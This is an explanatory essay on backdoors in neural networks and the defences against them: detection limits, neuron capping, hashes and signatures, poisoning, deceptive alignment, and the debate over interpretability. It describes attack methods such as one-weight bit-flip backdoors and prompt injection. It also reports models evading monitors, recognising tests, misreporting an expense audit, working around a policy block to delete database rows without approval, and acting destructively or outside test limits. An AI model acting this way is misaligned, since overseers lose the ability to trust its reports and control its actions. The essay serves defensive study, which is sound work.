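Computing time is the main obstacle. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defence exists for that class. Small decision trees are easier to defend than to learn, at least when all inputs are equally likely, because the defence only has to evaluate the tree once. But if indistinguishability obfuscation exists, no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so the same limit applies to networks in general. Networks produced by ordinary training may still be easier to defend than the worst case.

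The positive theorem assumes a random trigger, so it also doesn't cover OneFlip, whose attacker chooses the weight and then designs a trigger for it. The method of predicting the normal answer might still work against OneFlip in practice.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to make any backdoor harmless. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025) prove that this is possible for some tasks. Their method needs no access to the parameters and relies on regularities in the correct answers.

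In a toy version, inputs are strings of bits, and the correct answer is whether a fixed set of positions contains an odd number of 1s. To answer for an input x, the defender draws a random string r and makes a second string by flipping the bits of x wherever r has a 1. She runs the model on r and on the second string, and answers "odd" if exactly one of the two outputs is "odd". If the model is correct, this always gives the right answer for x.

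A trigger in the input x has no effect, because the model never receives x. It receives two strings, each completely random on its own. If the model is wrong on 1 percent of all strings, the chance that either reply is wrong is at most 2 percent, and repeating the procedure makes an error rarer.

Christiano and colleagues report that the published method works when the correct answer is an almost linear or almost polynomial function of the input, and that a related method for another mathematically defined class of functions produces an entire clean model. Recognising a stop sign has no known structure of this kind. Earlier, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that a defender can neutralise backdoors in sufficiently smooth models with a method related to averaging the model's answers over randomly altered copies of the input.

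Retraining also tries to remove backdoors without detecting them, but it doesn't guarantee their removal. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* tests this by retraining the final layers of backdoored networks on about 400 to 700 clean images. After 20 passes through the images, the attack success rate on SVHN fell from 80.4 to 3.1 percent for ResNet-18, but only from 75.5 to 71.1 percent for the small convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, the small network's clean accuracy recovered from 74.1 to 79.1 percent after one pass, but the trigger still worked more than 99 percent of the time, so a defender can't infer from recovered accuracy that the backdoor is gone.

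### Proofs based on understanding the network

Interpretability could contribute to a guarantee by making a proof about a network short enough to check. The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input, which is impossible for all but tiny networks. An analyst who knows how the network computes its answer may be able to prove a bound on its accuracy for many inputs at once.

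*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers, and compared many ways of constructing the proof. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main difficulty was noise in the weights that no explanation accounted for. A proof has to allow for the worst effect of this noise at each step, and these allowances add up. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to other small networks, with one hidden layer, that learn the multiplication tables of mathematical groups.

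Unlike testing, such a proof covers inputs that nobody has tried. But a network can satisfy a bound on average accuracy and still contain a backdoor. Suppose a network receives four numbers, each with 64 possible values, which gives about 16.8 million inputs. A proof that it is right on at least 99.9 percent of them still allows almost 16,800 errors, and a backdoor may need only one. To exclude a backdoor, the proof has to bound the network's worst behaviour on every input the attacker could submit, and someone has to specify which behaviour counts as wrong.

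### A narrow guarantee from capping one neuron

Guarantees about a single part of a network are much easier to obtain. Take a neuron in the layer before the class scores that never goes above 1 on a large set of clean images. An attacker raises its weight to the "dog" score to 1.5 and designs a trigger that drives the neuron to 10, adding 15 to the score. The defender now replaces the neuron's output h with

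min(h, 1).

With ReLU, h is never negative, so the capped output always lies between 0 and 1. The edited weight can then add at most 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 to the dog score. This limit holds for every image, including triggers designed by someone who knows about the cap, and the defender doesn't need to know whether anyone has changed the weight. If "dog" trails the leading class by more than 1.5 without this neuron's contribution, the neuron cannot make the network classify the image as "dog".

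Capping a neuron's activation at its maximum on a set of clean images doesn't change the network's output on those images. If the defender used 1,000 images and the next one comes from the same source, the chance that it activates the neuron above the cap is at most about one in 1,001. If the neuron was silent on all the clean images, its cap is 0, which is the same as deleting it.

The guarantee covers only what passes through this neuron. The trigger may also raise the dog score through other neurons, or lower the scores of other classes, as an adversarial example does. Capping every neuron bounds the whole score, but usually only loosely. For example, 512 neurons capped at 1, each with a weight of 0.1, could together add 51.2 to the score. With that many caps, up to about half of ordinary images could also exceed at least one, although most would probably do so only slightly.

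The limit of 1.5 also depends on the weight. An attacker who can write any value into the file could set the weight to 15, and the capped neuron could again add 15 to the score. The defender can read the weight and calculate the new limit, but that limit does not protect her if "dog" trails by only 12. To preserve clean accuracy, the attacker would pick a neuron that is almost always inactive but occasionally reaches 1. The cap also gives no protection if the attacker can remove it, or if the attacker planted the backdoor and slipped a triggered image into the defender's clean set before she measured the maximum.

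## The value of interpretability against different attackers

The fourth premise of the argument against interpretability is that a security tool must work even against an attacker who knows the tool. Anyone who wants a guarantee has to accept that standard. But not every defender needs interpretability to provide a guarantee, because threats differ greatly in what the defender can compare the model with and what else she can easily do.

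| Threat | What the defender can compare with | Cheapest defence | What interpretability can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering after release | the released file | a hash or signature, and protected memory | an explanation of the change |
| Malicious supplier | at best, the public model the supplier started from | a different supplier, or limits on what the model can do | a higher cost for the attacker |
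| Poisoned training data | the data, saved versions and retrained models | control over data sources | a search for behaviour that the attacker could not fine-tune |
| A model with hidden aims of its own | saved versions, but none known to be clean | tests, monitoring and limits on authority | evidence that does not depend on what the model writes |

### Tampering with a trusted model

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string, 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody can predict which ones without computing the hash. A defender who recorded the hash when she trusted the model can compute it again later and compare the two.

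To escape detection, an attacker would need a different file with the same hash. By the earlier count, a one-weight edit to a model with 7 billion weights can produce at most 2⁶⁵ different networks. If hashes behave like random strings, the chance that any of those networks shares the original's hash is about 2⁶⁵ / 2²⁵⁶, or 2⁻¹⁹¹. A hash detects a one-bit change as easily as the replacement of the whole model, even though such a small change gives interpretability methods almost nothing to analyze.

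The recorded hash has to be kept where the attacker can't change it. An attacker who can replace a model on a download page can probably replace the hash printed beside it too. Digital signatures let users detect such a replacement. The maker signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. But a signature protects only the users who check it, and only while the maker's key stays secret.

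A valid signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since. A model that already had a backdoor when its maker signed it will still pass signature checks. The signature also stops being valid when a user makes a legitimate change such as compressing the model, because this creates a new file with a new hash. Evans and Tanner showed that compression can also activate a prepared backdoor.

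An attacker can also leave the stored file intact and change the copy in memory, as OneFlip does by changing a weight after the computer has loaded it. The obvious protection is error-correcting memory, which is standard in servers. A common design adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, which lets it correct a single flipped bit, such as OneFlip's, and detect two. Three or more flips in the same 64 bits can go undetected, and researchers showed in 2019 that Rowhammer can sometimes produce them. Error correction is also off by default on some graphics cards.

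The defender can also hash the weights in memory while the model is running. A model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 14 gigabytes, so each check takes seven seconds at 2 gigabytes per second. Li and colleagues object that such checks are only periodic. If the defender runs one every ten minutes and the bit flip comes at a random moment, the backdoor works for five minutes on average before she finds it. That could be long enough for an attacker to get one fraudulent loan approved, but not to exploit the model for months.

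Keeping the weights secret also helps, because OneFlip's attacker has to know all of them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra lists stricter isolation and the encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) among the steps that protect internal development.

Once a hash fails to match, the defender can reload the original model and subtract it from the altered copy to find the edited weight. If she has kept a log of past inputs, she can run them through both copies and look for differing answers to find out when the attacker used the trigger. Neither step requires interpretability, but it becomes useful if she has no log and wants to know what the trigger looked like, since she can study what activates the neuron behind the edited weight. This kind of diagnosis is much easier than detecting a backdoor because she already knows where to look.

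### A malicious supplier

A malicious supplier can give a buyer a backdoored file with a valid signature. If the supplier started from a public model, the buyer can subtract that model's weights, but the difference will contain all the legitimate fine-tuning as well as any backdoor. The supplier also controls every weight, so he can run the published detection tools before release and keep adjusting the model until they find nothing. In 2026, researchers showed that an auditing tool can fail when the party who releases the model controls its weights.

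The fourth premise applies fully here, but a tool that fails to meet it may still be worth having. Suppose a scanner catches 80 percent of backdoored models, and each new version the supplier makes has an independent 20 percent chance of passing. If the supplier also has the scanner, he can test versions until one passes, which takes five on average. This is five times as much work for him, but the buyer learns nothing from the scan because she sees only the version that passed. If only the buyer has the scanner, the supplier gets one attempt and faces an 80 percent chance of exposure, which could deter a company with a reputation to lose. That protection lasts only as long as the supplier can't obtain a copy of the scanner.

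A model buyer may do better to spend her money on defenses other than interpretability. She could choose a supplier with more to lose if caught planting a backdoor, train a small model herself, or buy from two unrelated suppliers and compare the models' outputs on each input. If a yellow sticker on a stop sign triggered a backdoor in one model, the two would then disagree, unless both suppliers had planted the same backdoor. But models without backdoors also disagree. Two classifiers that are each right 90 percent of the time can differ on as many as 20 percent of ordinary images, so someone has to decide how to handle disagreements.

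Limits on what a model can do protect the buyer even when every inspection fails. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, applies this idea to agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a command line. He argues for securing the complete system, because a hidden policy may be harmless if the model has no authority to act on it. For example, an agent without permission to delete backups can't delete them, even if a trigger phrase activates a hidden policy to do so.

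In Matsuoka's main example, a company runs the same agent on many machines. A popular add-on or a shared memory record contains a dormant rule, and a routine-looking email activates it months later. Scanning the model's weights would not prevent this, because someone can put the rule into an agent's memory after a clean model is deployed. Replacing the model would not remove the rule either. The controls Matsuoka considers most reliable include an independent check on the agent's actions and backups that the agents cannot alter. These work wherever the rule is stored. His analysis combines attacks that researchers have demonstrated separately, and he found no public record of an incident that combined them all as of early August 2026.

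An image classifier has no tools, but other systems act on its answers. A car that also has a map of stop signs is less exposed to a backdoor in its camera system than one that relies on the camera alone.

### Poisoned training data

When the attacker can only slip examples into the training data, the defender is the developer. She has much more to work with than a buyer, including the data, saved versions of the model from each stage of training, and the option of retraining without a suspect source. The attacker has less control than a malicious supplier because training sets the weights, so he can't choose one parameter to edit. He also can't run the defender's tools on the finished model. At best, he can test the attack on a similar model of his own.

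Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports tests of the model at its release, shows some of what a developer can inspect. Anthropic automatically screened 15 percent of the transcripts from reinforcement learning. It also used layers of automatic summaries to examine more than a million training transcripts, and found a surprising number in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. These checks examined the model's behaviour during training and did not look for poisoned examples, but a buyer couldn't have done them.

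The easiest protection against poisoning is to control what enters the training set, by recording where each example came from and checking samples. If an attacker has scattered 20 poisoned examples through the data and the developer examines a random 15 percent, the chance that her sample contains none of them is 0.85²⁰, or about 4 percent. If there is only one poisoned example, which is enough for an attack in the linear models of Peinemann and colleagues, the chance of missing it is 85 percent. She also has to recognise a poisoned example, and one wrong label among millions may look like an ordinary mistake.

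Interpretability is more useful against an attacker who only contributes training data than against one who supplies the model. The developer can compare the model's weights from before and after training on the suspect data, and the attacker has no chance to disguise the difference. The same applies to a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data. The customer never edits the weights, so an audit that a malicious supplier could defeat may still work. If the audit reveals a likely trigger, the developer can search the training data for it, find where it came from and retrain without the data from that source.

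Interpretability could still miss a backdoor planted through training data. The most useful audits in the earlier tests relied on traces of the training data, and a backdoor that leaves weaker traces would be harder to find. But the hardest case for interpretability is a single edited weight in an otherwise unchanged network, and the attacker can't create that by supplying data, except in special models such as the linear one with an unused input.

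### A model with hidden aims of its own

A model may also deceive its testers without any outside attacker. *Deceptive alignment* is the possibility that an AI system works out what its training rewards and behaves accordingly, but acts differently when it finds clues that training is over. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* treats this as a special kind of backdoor. The well-behaved model corresponds to the original network, the deceptive model to the backdoored one, and the clues to the trigger.

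The analogy holds for testing, because in both cases good behaviour on ordinary inputs is weak evidence about behaviour on the inputs that matter. Some evidence also suggests that current models could find the clues they would need to tell a test from real use. In tests that the UK AI Security Institute contributed to the Opus 5 system card, the model distinguished real deployment data from synthetic copies 95 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the older Opus 4.7. The institute did not find that Opus 5 used this ability to hide anything, and the model did not sabotage safety research in any test where it had not been prompted to. But the institute could not rule out that models recognise a test and act on it without mentioning it, so it did not treat good results as firm evidence about behaviour in real use.

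The analogy is limited because a buyer of a tampered model could in principle obtain the original, whereas a deceptive model has no original. The developer has earlier versions, but she doesn't know which of them, if any, was free of the hidden aim. Comparing hashes doesn't help either, because she has no version she knows to be clean to compare against.

The centre's theorem on recognising triggers also assumes a random trigger, whereas a deceptive model's clues depend on its own reasoning. The theorem's defence trains new models on the suspect model's answers, and *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* acknowledges that this training could recreate the conditions that led to deception. Methods that favour simpler or more regular models might not help either, because pursuing an aim is a general strategy that such methods may favour.

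The defender benefits from being able to observe the whole of training, which the victim of a malicious supplier cannot do. In the cryptographic constructions, anyone with the attacker's secret key can easily identify the backdoored function, and the centre suggests that a record of training might similarly reveal a deceptive model.

A deceptive model also differs from the silent neuron of the earlier proof, which leaves nothing for an analyst to find on ordinary inputs. As the centre defines it, a deceptive model reasons about its training and decides to behave well, and it would have to do this, or something with the same effect, on ordinary inputs too. Its activations there could contain evidence of the reasoning, although an analyst might not recognise it. Ordinary training also adjusts all of a model's parameters, and nothing in it favours putting an aim into one weight. One-parameter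 backdoors therefore show that a network can contain behaviour that activations on ordinary inputs do not reveal, but they are poor evidence that training will produce behaviour hidden in this way.

Limiting a model's authority and monitoring what it does are the easiest defences to apply, and they also work for a model from an untrusted supplier. Monitoring is imperfect, however. Anthropic instructed Opus 5 to complete a harmful side task alongside its main task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Opus 5 succeeded in roughly 4 to 5 percent of attempts when the monitor could see its reasoning.

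### The dispute over interpretability as a safeguard

One view is that security is impossible without interpretability, because nobody can review a network's parameters the way they can review source code. Thompson's compiler seems to support this view, since a skilled reverse engineer could find his backdoor in the machine instructions even though the source code did not contain it.

In 2005 the computer scientist David Wheeler described a way to check for Thompson's backdoor without reverse engineering the compiler. The test uses a second, independent compiler to rebuild the suspect compiler from its source code, then compares the result with the suspect bit by bit. For a neural network, the equivalent would be to repeat the training from the same data and compare the weights. However, large training runs seldom produce exactly the same weights twice, and few buyers could afford one. The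 comparison with code therefore gives a good reason to want interpretability, but it doesn't establish that interpretability works or that it is the only method that can.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, expects interpretability to become a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive, vulnerability to jailbreaks and gaps in ability. He would bet strongly on reaching this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to be able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He wants such a test because a model's words are unreliable evidence of deception, much as asking people whether they are terrorists is an unreliable way to find terrorists. He also describes an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams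 found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

A scan that finds most problems would help greatly with accidental faults. It would help less against an attacker, who needs only one backdoor and can choose a kind the scan misses. Amodei recognises part of this difficulty when he compares the scan to a held-out test set, the examples a developer keeps out of training so that they remain a fair check. Training a model to pass the scan would destroy the scan's value as an independent check, and consulting it too often while adjusting the model would gradually do the same.

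For example, suppose a scan misses 10 percent of deceptive models, and a developer who isn't trying to fool it keeps making new versions until one passes. If all the versions are deceptive and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. A malicious supplier can repeat this process deliberately, and is therefore the worst case for this kind of test.

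Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to hope that interpretability would provide a dependable test for deceptive AI. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he agrees that judging a model only by its outputs has serious flaws, but argues that interpretability has flaws just as deep. Networks represent many concepts in overlapping groups of neurons, the tools that separate them introduce errors, and failing to find a deceptive mechanism does not show that there isn't one. He doubts that any current approach can provide high reliability for systems far more intelligent than people, where high reliability means something like a 99.9 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe. He still wants interpretability among the safeguards, because its mistakes are likely to differ from those of other methods.

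One commenter on the post suggested a way around the problem of proving a negative. Someone who understood 99.9 percent of a model could run only that part, leaving out anything hidden in the rest. Another commenter doubted that this was realistic, since the best explanations so far cover perhaps 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny components they address. In a model with 7 billion weights, the unexplained 0.1 percent would be 7 million weights, any of which could be the one edited to create a one-parameter backdoor. Inspecting the other 99.9 percent would not protect against such an edit, but leaving out the unexplained weights would remove the backdoor, as pruning silent neurons does.

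Another commenter thought Nanda was too generous to methods that rely on outputs. Companies train their products hard to sound friendly, but the models in most published experiments have had little such training, so outputs may reveal less in practice than in research. A reply pointed out that researchers working on AI control usually assume that output-based methods fail, and rely on what the model cannot do.

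Nanda had considered it an easier gain to monitor a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Events since then have weakened this alternative. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when OpenAI's testers instructed it to, but they saw no sign that it did so unprompted, and it broke safety rules less often than the earlier model. OpenAI still concluded that auditing needs techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the release, complains that the company had no promising substitute ready and did not audit the model with other techniques that examine its internals. OpenAI does use such techniques elsewhere, and its *Path to Astra* mentions classifiers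 that read activations to detect attempts to use its models for cyberattacks.

These classifiers are close to what Nanda now recommends. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that his team has stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering and now does work it can test on current models. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. In *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model is not deceptive, and doesn't expect anything else to either.

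However, a probe has to learn from examples. Developers have plenty of examples of people asking for help with cyberattacks, but a defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger has no examples of the backdoor in action. So a method can work well against misuse and still be of little use against a backdoor.

A more sceptical essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argues that anything one wants to do with interpretability is probably better done without it. This is plainly right for detecting a tampered file, because checking the hash takes less work and is more certain. The argument is less convincing for a model with hidden aims, because the main alternatives rely on the model's outputs, which may be becoming less informative.

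### What developers claim for white-box audits

Anthropic's system cards from 2026 show how one developer uses interpretability before a release. The February card for Claude Opus 4.6 had sections on comparing models by their internals and on suppressing the internal signs that a model thinks it is being tested. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

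The July card for Opus 5 describes such an audit in more detail. Anthropic used a *natural language autoencoder*, which turns a model's activations at each token into a short text description. A version of Claude, acting as investigator, read these descriptions alongside the transcripts and looked for differences between what the model wrote and what its activations seemed to represent. People then reviewed a summary of the findings.

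In one transcript, the model was auditing expenses and noticed that it might count a receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap, but the final report contained the double charge without the note. The decoded descriptions at the tokens where it wrote this plan included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. In another transcript, the model used a workaround after a policy block stopped it from deleting rows in a database. The descriptions just before the workaround suggested that the model represented the user as having approved the deletion, which the user had not done.

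These findings are useful because the text alone would not have shown why the model behaved as it did. But the investigator worked mainly on transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, most of them from an early version of the model. The audit therefore diagnosed known problems and does not show how often the same method would find unknown ones. A backdoor whose trigger never came up would have left no suspicious transcript to examine. Anthropic presents the audit as a check on the reliability of its behavioural tests, which a clever enough model could fool, and does not claim that the audit rules out hidden aims or planted triggers.

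The descriptions could also be wrong. Claude models did much of the investigating and summarising, and they may share assumptions with the model under examination. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes this criticism of an earlier card and concludes that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, though it finds no evidence that the model was unsafe.

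In July, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misaligned behaviour as very low. By September, its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had raised the rating to low. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which models went outside the planned limits of cybersecurity tests, so these incidents counted for more than any reassurance from the audits. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on stress-testing alignment, wrote in September that auditing was "starting to get really hard" and needed new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

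### Combining imperfect defences

A layer in a larger defence is worth having if it stops some attacks that the other layers miss and doesn't take too much money or effort, even if it doesn't meet the standard of the fourth premise. So the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that interpretability is worth little, unless interpretability is the only protection or fails in the same cases as the other layers.

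Anthropic's tests of *prompt injection*, in which someone hides a malicious instruction in material that an agent reads, give some idea of what a second layer of defence can contribute. In coding tasks, 0.56 percent of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded without additional safeguards, compared with 0.18 percent when probes inspected the incoming material. The number of scenarios with at least one successful attack fell from 13 to 4 out of 40. For Mythos 5, however, the share of successful attacks hardly changed with probes, and the number of vulnerable scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The attacker had practised on earlier models, so someone who had studied the new model and its probes may succeed more often than these figures suggest.

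For web browsing, Anthropic combined probes on incoming material with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. None of 1,290 attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, compared with 3.7 percent without these safeguards. If the attempts were independent, the 3/n rule puts the success rate of such attacks below about 0.23 percent, but this bound does not apply to other kinds of attack.

The value of a second check depends heavily on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. If two checks each miss 20 percent of attacks independently, together they miss 4 percent. But if both examine activations on the same ordinary inputs, and the attacker has edited a weight connected to a neuron that those inputs never activate, both miss the backdoor every time. A hash of the file would catch the edit if someone made it after release. If the supplier made it before signing the file, the buyer could still limit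 the harm by capping the neuron's activation or by not basing important decisions on the model's answer alone.
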